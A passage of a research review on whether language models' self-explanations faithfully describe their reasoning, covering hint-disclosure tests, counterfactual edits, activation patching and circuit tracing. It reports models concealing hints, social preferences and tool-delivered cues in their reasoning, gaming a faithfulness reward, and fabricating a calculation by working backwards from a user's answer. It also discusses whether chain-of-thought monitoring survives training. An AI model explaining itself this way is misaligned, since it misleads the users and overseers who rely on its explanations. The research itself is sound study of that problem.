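In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted text into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed, instead of using attributions. The insertion was either a random word, such as "secretly", or a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is C". They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. An explanation earned a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that had not, and 0 otherwise.

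Insertions changed the answer in half of the examples, so a model that always or never mentioned them would be rewarded half the time. It would score 0 on the main measure, Phi-CCT, which is the correlation between whether the insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. If mentions are as common as changed answers, a correlation of 0.66 means that the explanation correctly mentions or omits the insertion in about 83% of cases.

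The scores below are for models that Cheah and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of insertion. The new datasets contain common-sense and multi-step questions.

| Model and insertion | Before training | After training | New datasets, before | New datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, random words | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3 8B, random words | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
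| Llama 3.1 8B, hints | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 8B, hints | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

The 0.69 highlighted in the abstract is by far the best result on new datasets. With random words, neither model scored clearly higher on those datasets after training than before.

Hints may transfer better than random words because they allow a shortcut. When the model writes its explanation, it can see both the hint and its own answer. If the hint is that a teacher believes the answer is C, and the model has chosen C, the hint probably led to that choice. A model could therefore do well by mentioning the hint whenever it matches the answer, without any information about how it reached that answer. An outside observer could apply the same rule. Random words don't point to a particular answer, so the rule doesn't work for them. Explanations produced this way would still be useful, since they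 would reveal influences that the untrained models left out, but they would not show that the model had learned to report on its own reasoning.

Transfer between the two kinds of insertion is harder to assess because the paper's text and results table give different scores. In the text, Llama scored 0.178 on hints after training on random words, which Cheah and colleagues interpret as a sign that it had learned an abstract rule. The table gives only 0.057 for that case and lists 0.178 for the reverse, training on hints and testing on random words. Qwen showed no clear transfer in either direction.

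Cheah and colleagues checked whether the models had learned to exploit the reward. Explanations became shorter, especially when they mentioned no insertion, but they did not copy more of the question. However, the reward depends only on whether the inserted word appears in the explanation. These checks would therefore miss explanations that earn the reward by using the word without acknowledging its effect on the answer. In one printed example, inserting "tutorially" led Llama to answer that Remy needed to make sure some directions were accurate. The trained model explained that Remy would continue "without worrying about making sure they are accurate or organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation earned the full reward, although it contradicts the answer and does not mention the word's effect.

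Training models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer raised the correlation with the truth to about 0.5–0.7 on familiar data. But these models still failed to mention the insertion's influence in their ordinary explanations, so being able to detect an influence when asked evidently does not lead a model to disclose it.

### When the score is also the target

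In all three studies, a higher score could mean that the model reports its reasoning better, that its explanations now use wording that raises the score, or that it now reaches its answers differently. A measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it, a problem usually called *Goodhart's law*.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes an extreme case, in which a simple wrapper around an existing model raises its faithfulness scores without changing any prediction or explanation on the test set. The scores depend on how the model responds when words are hidden, and the wrapper can change those responses without affecting others. LIME and the tests by Doi and colleagues also hide words. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a wrapper by accident, but it can change how a model handles texts with missing words, which users rarely submit.

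Training for self-consistency could make a model's explanations more faithful by changing how it reaches its answers. For example, the model might come to rely on the evidence it cites instead of on a teacher's hint. But its explanations would then describe the trained model, so someone who wanted to understand the original would learn little from them.

Before training, Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed the model's answer, and they did not update these labels during training. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the model's answers drifting towards the old labels, but they measured neither the drift nor the effect on accuracy. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the final test uses the trained model's current answers, as one passage states, or the original model's, as the limitations section states. If it uses the original model's answers, the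 scores partly measure how well the new explanations describe the old model.

Several measurements outside the training target would help to tell the possibilities apart:

| Measurement | Expected result if only the reporting improved | Did the studies make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare individual answers and their attributions before and after training | Little change | No. Admoni and Doi report accuracy; Cheah reports neither |
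| Score a summary of the question, or an argument for a rejected answer | No rise in agreement | No |
| Use a different attribution method | A rise here too, if both methods measure what the answer depended on | Admoni did and found no reliable rise |
| Make random edits to the input | Answers change as often as before | No |
| Ask a reader to predict the model's answers to changed inputs | Better predictions | No |

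Testing a model on new datasets can show that it has learned more than its training examples, but this alone can't show that its explanations describe its reasoning accurately. A habit of wording can carry over to new questions just as well as a habit of accurate reporting.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested models before and after they were trained to explain their unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Other language models, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, had to predict what each model would do when the prompt changed, with and without its explanation. Before training, the explanations did not help. After training, they helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations contained specific, confident and often wrong claims about what would change the model's behaviour.

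## Does testing what the explanation says give stronger evidence?

Attribution agreement does not depend on what an explanation means, so a true reason and its denial can get the same score. We can instead predict what the model should do on a changed input if its stated reason is true, and then check. In the museum example, moving Mira to another town would show whether the model requires visitors to be residents as well as students, which the attributions could not show. Deleting "dull" from a film review tests the claim that the word did not affect the verdict.

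One drawback of these tests, which CC-SHAP avoids, is that someone has to decide what an explanation implies about other inputs. The main designs differ in how they make that decision.

### Removing or replacing the stated reason

One solution is to ask for explanations in a form that leaves little to interpret. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked models to name the decisive words, blank them out, or edit the text so that the answer should change. Doi and colleagues later adopted these three forms for training.

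In one example, they asked the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 whether a candidate was a good fit for a senior software job, and it answered no. They then asked for an edit of at most five words that would make it answer yes. The model changed "Bachelor in Biology" to "BSc in CS". In a new session, they gave it the edited résumé, and it answered yes, so the explanation passed. In the original session, the model might have answered yes only because they had asked for an edit that would produce that answer.

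For the other two forms, the test is whether the model can still answer without the words its explanation names. Madsen and colleagues replaced each of these words with a marker for redacted text and allowed the model to answer "unknown". The explanation failed if the model still classified a film review as positive without the words it had said were necessary.

Tests of five models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on four tasks found no form of explanation that was reliable across them. Llama 2 70B's edits worked consistently only on film reviews, while its lists of decisive words worked only on simple location puzzles and on judging whether one text follows from another. Even on film reviews, the most faithful form was editing the text for Llama 2, naming the decisive words for Mistral 7B and blanking them out for Falcon 40B. Rewording the prompts made little difference for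 Llama 2 70B, so its failures probably weren't due to a particular phrasing.

A model could pass the test by blanking out the whole review, although Madsen and colleagues did not see this happen. A long list of words is also more likely to pass than a short one. Blanking out the same number of randomly chosen words would show how often the gaps alone make a model answer "unknown".

Madsen and colleagues treat these checks as measures of faithfulness, while Parcalabescu and Frank hold that they measure only consistency between outputs. The disagreement is clearest in a case Madsen and colleagues describe. They suggest that a model with no ability to model itself might pass if it imitates people well enough both when it classifies a text and when it edits one, and they would still call its explanations faithful.

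The strength of the evidence seems to depend on what the explanation claims. "Without these words, the sentiment can't be determined" is a claim about behaviour, which the check tests directly. "I rejected the candidate because a biology degree doesn't teach programming" also gives the reasoning behind the decision. The edited résumé supports the claim that the degree mattered, but the model could have rejected the candidate because successful applicants in its training text usually had computing degrees. The check therefore gives better evidence about which changes matter than attribution agreement does, but it doesn't test the rest of the explanation.

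The problem persists in newer models. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether two records, such as two camera listings, described the same product. Across ten datasets, the models' explanations of which details mattered were often unstable and only weakly faithful. External methods, which involve repeatedly editing the records and checking whether the answer changes, were more reliable but needed much more computation. Teofili and colleagues then used the self-explanations to choose which edits to try first. This produced explanations of comparable quality with as little as a tenth of the computation, which suggests that even unreliable self-explanations can be useful if somebody checks them.

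### Do larger models explain themselves better?

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, repeated the editing test on ten models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another. They then made a minimal edit that should reverse their own answer. The table gives the share of edits that did so under the basic prompt:

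| Model | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 81% | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 92% | 95% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 94% | 94% |

Using these and two other prompts, Kalyvas and colleagues estimate that success rises by 12 percentage points each time a model's size doubles, with a 95% interval of 9 to 15 points. They describe this as a summary of their results rather than a causal estimate. The estimate also shouldn't be extended to larger models, because success rates are already close to 100%. On film reviews, Llama's rate rose 77 points between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but less than 3 points between 8 billion and 70 billion.

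Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own predictions. But a model can also succeed by writing text that almost any competent reader would classify differently. In one published example, "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". That edit would probably reverse any good sentiment classifier's answer, so its success is weak evidence about how this particular model works. If edits written by one model reversed another model's answers just as often, the improvement with size would mostly reflect general skill at the task.

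They also compared the edits with the words that human annotators had marked as evidence. Larger models made a greater share of their changes within the marked evidence, but this measures plausibility, since a model may rely on evidence that people would not choose. When the prompt asked the models to name their reasons before editing, the edits became smaller and closer to the human evidence in 15 of 20 settings. The explanations were not much more faithful, however. Averaged over all settings, the edits reversed the answer 63% of the time, compared with 62% for the basic prompt and 65% when the model could see its earlier answer in the conversation.

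### Comparing cited concepts with causal effects

Most explanations are free text and cite ideas such as age or experience rather than single words. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) compared the concepts a model cites with those that change its answers. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations mentioned age, skills and character but never gender.

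To measure this systematically, Matton and colleagues estimated the causal effect of each concept C in a question x:

$$CE(x, C) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D_{KL}\bigl(P(Y \mid x_k)\,\|\,P(Y \mid x)\bigr)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_K$ are versions of the question that differ only in C, and P(Y) gives the probabilities of the model's possible answers. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. A second number is the share of the model's explanations that present C as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across the concepts in a question. It is high if the model mostly cites the concepts that affect its answers and omits the others.

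GPT-4o listed the concepts, rewrote the questions and judged which concepts each explanation cited. Matton and colleagues collected 50 responses to each version, and used a statistical model that pools information across questions to reduce noise. They did this for 30 questions designed to elicit social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The brackets give 90% intervals:

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
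|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, but the individual cases are more informative. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks which is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this could not be determined, citing the ambiguity of the men's actions. When Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, GPT-4o often picked the man who had asked for help with measurements. Mentioning wealth had a large effect (0.64) on its answers, but none of its explanations cited it. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches models to avoid judgements when social identity is involved, and that the explanations leave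 this influence out.

In one medical case, a cheerleader with signs of an eating disorder collapsed at practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choice of treatment, at 0.32. The explanations never cited it, but all of them cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. A doctor who read these explanations would have a poor idea of what the recommendation depended on.

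A single correlation can hide such patterns. On the bake-sale question, GPT-3.5 scored 0.72, even though wealth had a substantial effect and the model's explanations almost never mentioned it. Claude scored 0.45, but all three concepts had effects of about 0.03, which leaves almost no variation for a correlation to measure. Claude's score probably reflects the pooling across questions more than this question, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 1.00.

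### Predicting the model with and without its explanation

Mayne and colleagues avoid having to classify the cited concepts by giving the explanation to another model. This predictor sees a question, the original model's answer and a similar question, and predicts how the original model will answer the second one. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The score, called normalized simulatability gain, is

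$$NSG = \frac{Acc_{with} - Acc_{without}}{1 - Acc_{without}}$$

where Acc is the share of correct predictions. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it has removed a third of the errors and scores 0.33. The figure is a net one, because explanations can also turn correct predictions into wrong ones.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions. The tasks included diagnosing heart disease, predicting whether an employee would leave, and deciding whom a self-driving car should hit. In the tasks based on tables of records, the two questions in a pair differed in at most two features. Explanations from every model raised the average accuracy of five predictors, by 4 to 11 percentage points. Depending on the model, the explanations corrected between 11% and about 37% of the predictors' errors.

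Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer twice. A predictor that knew the most likely answer to every question would have scored 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores were 36% and 35%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in 13% to 15% of cases for the smallest models, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. If these figures include cases that all five predictors would have got wrong anyway, they overstate how often explanations mislead. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 let it continue and explained that when the numbers were equal, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the testers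 swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and hit the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

That example, which looks like a hidden social preference, may not be typical. In the income prediction task, explanations were more likely to mislead if education or occupation changed between the two questions, but not if sex, race or age did. Mayne and colleagues infer that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant facts. Scores on ethics were still poor, averaging 6% on the driving dilemmas compared with 43% on diabetes.

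The most important control replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. Averaged by family, the original explanations scored 30% to 36% and the replacements 28% to 33%. The originals scored higher in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves.

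In the same figures, an outsider's explanation provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. The predictor seems to be helped mostly by a sensible account of why any capable model would give that answer. The remaining advantage is more relevant to faithfulness, but it may also have ordinary causes. Many of the models could draw on their own reasoning text when they explained their answers, and the Gemma 3 models, which had no such text, had the smallest advantage.

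These results also come from yes-or-no decisions, mostly about short records with a fixed list of features. *Would this change your answer?* used open-ended prompts and found no benefit from explanations before training. The different tasks may explain the different results, since it is much easier to say which feature mattered when there are only ten.

### Do models disclose the hints they follow?

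A chain of thought can contain hundreds of statements, and it is hard to derive a prediction from each, so researchers often introduce a reason themselves. In the Biasing Features test, they add a hint towards a wrong answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this design to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). Turpin and colleagues attributed answers to authority figures, or arranged example questions so that the answers followed a positional pattern. These cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude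 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

Those rates are low, but older models may have been worse. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) scored models on whether they mentioned the cues that changed their answers and left out the cues that didn't. On a scale from 0 to 100, DeepSeek-R1 scored between 0 and 61 across seven scenarios, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, never scored above 9.

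Young repeated Chen and colleagues' test on 12 open models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and similar hints. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases with text-based hints, and acknowledged the hint in 70% of them. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relationship to model size.

This is not good evidence that disclosure has improved since Chen and colleagues' study. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate rose from 39% to 75%. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Young also scored every case in two ways, and the choice of method made a large difference:

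| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keyword search, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 36% | 69% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this is the answer" | 54% | 97% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 70% | 60% |
| "The grading system expects this answer" | 78% | 81% |
| Answer obtained through unauthorised access | 79% | 88% |
| All hints | 70% | 83% |

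The keyword search counted any mention of the professor, while Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A chain of thought that mentions the professor but argues for the same answer on other grounds could pass the first test and fail the second. Automated judges also make clear mistakes. In one setup that Zaman and Srivastava used to detect disclosures, only 36% of the disclosures the judge reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones.

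The low rate for the first hint in the table may have another cause. That hint changed the answer in only about 11% of runs, and some of those changes may have been coincidences, since even irrelevant text can tip a close decision. A model can't be expected to disclose the hint as an influence when the change was a coincidence.

Models may also acknowledge an influence in their reasoning but not in their final answers. In a rougher keyword count, Young found an acknowledgement in about 88% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, but the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so many final answers may have been too short to include reasons. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) avoids this problem by asking for explanations. Researchers inserted reasoning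 into a model's chain of thought, confirmed that it changed the answer and then asked the model to explain. When the inserted reasoning was blatantly inappropriate, the models almost never acknowledged it. Even Qwen3-235B, which often disclosed plausible inserted reasoning, acknowledged the inappropriate kind only 18% of the time.

### Hints that arrive through tools

In practice, a model may learn what a user wants to hear from an email or a saved profile rather than an explicit hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this with 15 open models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters. In one scenario, a county board was voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the cue revealed the user's politics. The cue appeared in either the user's message or a tool's output, and it either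 summarised the preference or left the model to infer it from raw material such as emails.

Gema and colleagues checked whether models stated in their chain of thought that they were going to tailor their answer to the user's preference. Mentioning the cue was not enough. All 15 models stated this less often when the cue came from a tool than when identical text was in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

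Each preference had only two sides, so some answers must have matched the cue by coincidence. If cues from tools influenced the models less, coincidences would make up a larger share of the matching answers, and disclosure would look rarer for that reason alone. This could explain part of OLMo's gap, because OLMo seldom followed cues from tools. It is less likely to explain why the gap appeared in every model.

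A replication from October 2026, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, is more encouraging. It gave eleven models hints that they had to decode before using them. The models usually wrote out their use of the hint, even when they could have decoded it without writing out the steps. Nobody had told them to hide it, and the paper warns that this behavior could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor.

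Whether a chain of thought mentions a hint does not settle whether it is faithful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each reasoning step changed a small Qwen model's chance of reaching a given answer. With a hint in the prompt, the model chose the hinted answer 95% of the time, and usually no step made a lasting difference, not even the steps that mentioned the hint. Those mentions were true, since the hint had influenced the answer, but the reasoning around them was mostly superfluous. Zaman and Srivastava found that chains of thought that never mention a hint can also carry its influence to the answer, so they call such texts incomplete rather than unfaithful. The omission is still a serious failure for a reader who needs to know that the model followed a hint.

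### The limits of changed inputs

All of these tests check only the changes that somebody tried. If a patient's record has ten yes-or-no features, there are 55 ways to change one or two of them and 1,023 ways to change any number. An explanation could predict the results of all 55 correctly and still be wrong about a patient who differs in five features. If an explanation passes all 50 checks chosen at random from the cases that matter, its failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. That bound doesn't hold if the cases were not chosen at random.

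Hint tests are particularly narrow, since a model that discloses the influence of a professor's opinion may still leave out a preference for one gender. Mayne and colleagues also expect these tests to become less useful as stronger models stop following hints, because a hint can only test an explanation if it changes the answer. The models Young tested still switched to the hinted answer in 20% to 45% of runs.

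A changed input may also no longer resemble anything the model would normally see. This is obvious for reviews full of redaction markers, but it can also happen with fluent edits. When Mayne and colleagues applied Matton and colleagues' method to breast cancer records, it produced medically inconsistent patients. A model's response to an impossible patient may be weak evidence of how it responds to real ones.

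Changing one concept at a time also misses concepts that can stand in for each other, just as hiding one word at a time misses redundant words. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails on correlated concepts and suggest changing several together. Mayne and colleagues reduce both problems by using real records that differ in up to two features, but this requires a dataset with enough similar cases.

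The last limitation is that different processes can produce the same answers, and more and better edits would not remove it. A model that replies that 3! is 6 might explain that it multiplied 1, 2 and 3. It may have, or it may have memorised a table of factorials. The explanation correctly predicts that it will answer 24 for 4! and 120 for 5! in either case. A number too large for the table might reveal the difference, but for every input the table covers, a model that multiplies and a model that uses the table would give the same answers, and the explanation would be true of only the first.

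## What do measurements of the model's internal computation add?

A model that computes factorials by multiplying should differ internally from one that looks them up in a memorised table, because only the first computes an intermediate product. Researchers with a model's weights can read and change its internal states while it runs, so they can look for that product and test whether the answer depends on it.

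Some researchers have used this access to build a more detailed version of attribution agreement. Others have traced how a model reached an answer and compared that process with the method given in the model's explanation.

### Activation patching in three runs

A transformer passes text through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer updates a list of numbers, called its hidden state, using the states of that token and the tokens before it. Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes.

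Take the prompt "Paris is the capital of", with invented probabilities:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt and gives "France" a probability of 0.90.
2. In the corrupted run, researchers replace "Paris" with "Rome", and the probability of "France" falls to 0.02.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the Rome prompt again, but the researchers overwrite its hidden state for "Rome" at layer 5 with the clean run's state for "Paris". The probability of "France" rises to 0.62.

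The causal effect of that state on an output y is

$$p_{patched}(y) - p_{corrupted}(y)$$

which here is 0.62 − 0.02 = 0.60. Replacing the word lowered the probability by 0.88, so this single state restores about two-thirds of the loss. If the same patch had no effect at layer 20, the model would already have passed the information on to later tokens by then.

An input attribution could show only that "Paris" affected the output. Patching also shows where in the network that information was when it had its effect, and it compares the prompt with a sensible alternative. CC-SHAP never makes that comparison because it only hides words.

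How the input is corrupted affects the results. Some earlier studies added random noise to the numbers that represent a word. When Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) tried this on ComVE in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, the model gave both possible answers similar probabilities, as if it could no longer do the task. When they replaced the words instead, the model switched from one answer to the other, so they used word replacement.

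### A matrix for the answer and a matrix for the explanation

Yeo and colleagues built a measure of agreement from these effects and called it Causal Faithfulness. They patch one token at one layer, record the effect on the answer's probability, and repeat this for every combination of token and layer. The results form a matrix $C^a$ with a row for each token and a column for each layer. They do the same for each token of the explanation and average the results into a second matrix, $C^e$. The score is the cosine similarity between the two:

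$$\text{CaF} = \frac{\sum_{i,l} C^a_{i,l}\, C^e_{i,l}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,l} (C^a_{i,l})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,l} (C^e_{i,l})^2}}$$

Here i is the token and l is the layer. Scores run from −1 to 1, as with CC-SHAP.

Including the layers makes this comparison more demanding. In a post-hoc explanation, the question comes before both the answer and the explanation, and the question's hidden states depend only on the text up to that point, so the model can use the same states to produce both. A high score is evidence that it did, which is a stronger finding than that both outputs depended on the same words. It also makes it less likely that separate parts of the network produce the answer and the explanation, which is Parcalabescu and Frank's extreme case.

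But the matrices cover only the question. They leave out what the model computes while writing the explanation, when it could turn accurate information into a false account.

The measure also lacks one of CC-SHAP's main advantages, because somebody has to write the alternative input. For two of their three tasks, Yeo and colleagues took the words that human annotators had marked as important and edited them by hand so that the correct answer changed. The replacement must have the same number of tokens as the original. Patching also provides no information about tokens before the edit, whose states are the same in both runs, so the researchers favoured examples with the important words near the beginning. Patching each token separately at each layer would take 1,300 runs for a 50-token question and a 26-layer model.

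### The check on SHAP

Yeo and colleagues argue that SHAP is unreliable for this purpose because it runs the model on fragments of text unlike its usual input. To test this, they gave the chat version of Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, pairs of statements from ComVE. One statement in each pair was sensible and the other went against common sense, and the two differed in only a few words. When the model judged both statements correctly, the researchers checked whether each method gave those few words a higher average score than the rest.

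When the model read the sensible version (the counterfactual case), SHAP ranked the decisive words higher in only 12% of instances. Activation patching did so in nearly 95% of instances across both versions.

The design of this comparison favours patching. The decisive words are the ones the researchers replaced, so at the start of the network the clean and corrupted runs differ only at those words. Copying the initial state of any other word therefore changes nothing. Copying another word's state can have an effect only after the model has passed information about the replaced words to it. A figure near 95% therefore partly reflects how patching works.

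The methods also measure different things. SHAP estimates how much each word contributes compared with when it is hidden, while patching estimates what matters for the difference between two particular sentences. In "lobsters live in the ocean", the word "lobsters" may contribute as much as "ocean" to the judgement that the sentence makes sense, even though only "ocean" distinguishes the sentence from the absurd version.

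Still, 12% is surprisingly low, because random scores would put the decisive words ahead about half the time. This result gives some reason to doubt that SHAP identifies what would change this model's answer. That doubt does not depend on the theorem on attribution limits, whose conditions CC-SHAP does not meet.

### Where the two measures disagree

Yeo and colleagues then applied both measures to six Gemma-2 models on 100 examples from each of three tasks. The peer-reviewed version of November 2025 gives the same numbers as the earlier preprint. These rows show how far apart the measures can be:

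| Model | Task | Accuracy | CC-SHAP | Causal Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | ComVE | 52% | 0.82 | −0.06 |
| 27B | ComVE | 86% | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| 2B chat | ComVE | 69% | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| 2B | E-SNLI | 59% | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| 27B chat | CoS-E | 76% | 0.15 | 0.37 |

The 2B and 27B models have the same CC-SHAP score on ComVE, but patching shows no agreement for the 2B model and moderate agreement for the 27B model. Across all 18 combinations of model and task, the two measures correlate at only about 0.18.

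Causal Faithfulness seems more sensible for the 2B model on ComVE. The model was right 52% of the time on a task with two possible answers, so it probably understood little about the statements that an explanation could report. But the score of −0.06 doesn't necessarily mean that the explanations misdescribed anything. If replacing the decisive words hardly changed the answer's probability, the answer matrix would contain mostly noise, and noise has a similarity of about zero with anything.

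The CC-SHAP figures are also strangely high. Parcalabescu and Frank's averages never exceeded 0.35, while 16 of the 18 averages here do. Different models and prompts may explain part of the gap, but it is so large that the 0.82 should not be compared with scores from the earlier study.

Causal Faithfulness was higher for the chat version than for the base version in all nine comparisons, and Yeo and colleagues conclude that chat training makes explanations more faithful. That may be true, but the prompts also differed, since the base models received three worked examples and the chat models received none. Chat models were usually more accurate too, so replacing the decisive words probably had clearer effects on their answers.

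### Internal agreement is still agreement

Causal Faithfulness is computed without using the meaning of an explanation, so a false explanation can score highly. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), the preprint of the same study, gives an example in which one sentence mentions blue curtains and the other mentions red ones. The chat version of Gemma-2 2B explained that the sentence gave no information about the colour of the curtains. This is plainly false, but the explanation scored 0.74, far above the model's average of 0.11 on the task.

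The model's internal states for "blue" and "red curtains" affect its false explanation as well as its answer. This is the same problem as with the denial that "dull" affected a film review, but it occurs deeper in the network.

Yeo and colleagues accept that complete faithfulness would require reverse-engineering the model, and they present their measure as a step in that direction. It gets closer than a comparison of words alone because it also compares hidden states. The size of the improvement is unknown because they did not test the measure on explanations known to be true or false. Zaman and Srivastava ran such a test on CC-SHAP by editing facts stored in the models.

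### How a model adds 36 and 59

A more direct approach is to find out what the model did and compare it with what the model wrote. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in 2024.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model used two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the result, adding "something near 36" to "something near 60" to produce "the sum is near 92". The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, and determined that the sum ends in 5. Together, the two results gave the model's answer, 95.

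When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but it isn't the one the researchers found in the model's computation. They repeated the analysis on the longer prompt that contained this exchange, and the same two paths produced the 95.

The reply is partly right. The model did combine the 6 and the 9 to get a final 5, much as a person who knows the addition table would. But the reply is wrong to describe carrying a 1, because the researchers found that the model estimated the total instead. Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and by that standard the explanation deserves some credit for the last digit.

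The tests discussed so far would probably miss the error. The answer and the explanation both depend on the tokens "36" and "59", so attribution agreement could easily be high, although nobody seems to have measured it. If the researchers changed 59 to 58, a reader could use the explanation to correctly predict the model's answer, 94, and still have a false idea of how the model adds.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while training shaped its circuits for addition in whatever way produced correct sums, so the explanation did not have to match the computation. People can make similar mistakes about themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments from 1977 in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were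 demonstrably not the causes.

### How the researchers traced the paths

A language model's individual neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for part of the network that is easier to interpret. It contains 30 million units called features, few of which are active at any one time. Many features correspond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas or a number ending in 6.

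For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph of which active features influenced which others, from the input words to the output. They removed the connections that contributed little and grouped features with similar meanings by hand. Because the graph describes the substitute model, they treated it as a hypothesis about the original model. They tested it by suppressing or swapping features in the original and checking whether the output changed as predicted.

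The addition feature passed such a test in an unexpected setting. It was also active when the model read a citation to volume 36 of a journal and had to predict the year of publication. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998, which has the expected last digit because 9 plus 9 is 18.

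### Unfaithful chains of thought

Researchers can apply the same method to reasoning that comes before the answer. In one case, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model cannot compute this cosine directly, but it wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, as though it had calculated this. The graph showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5.

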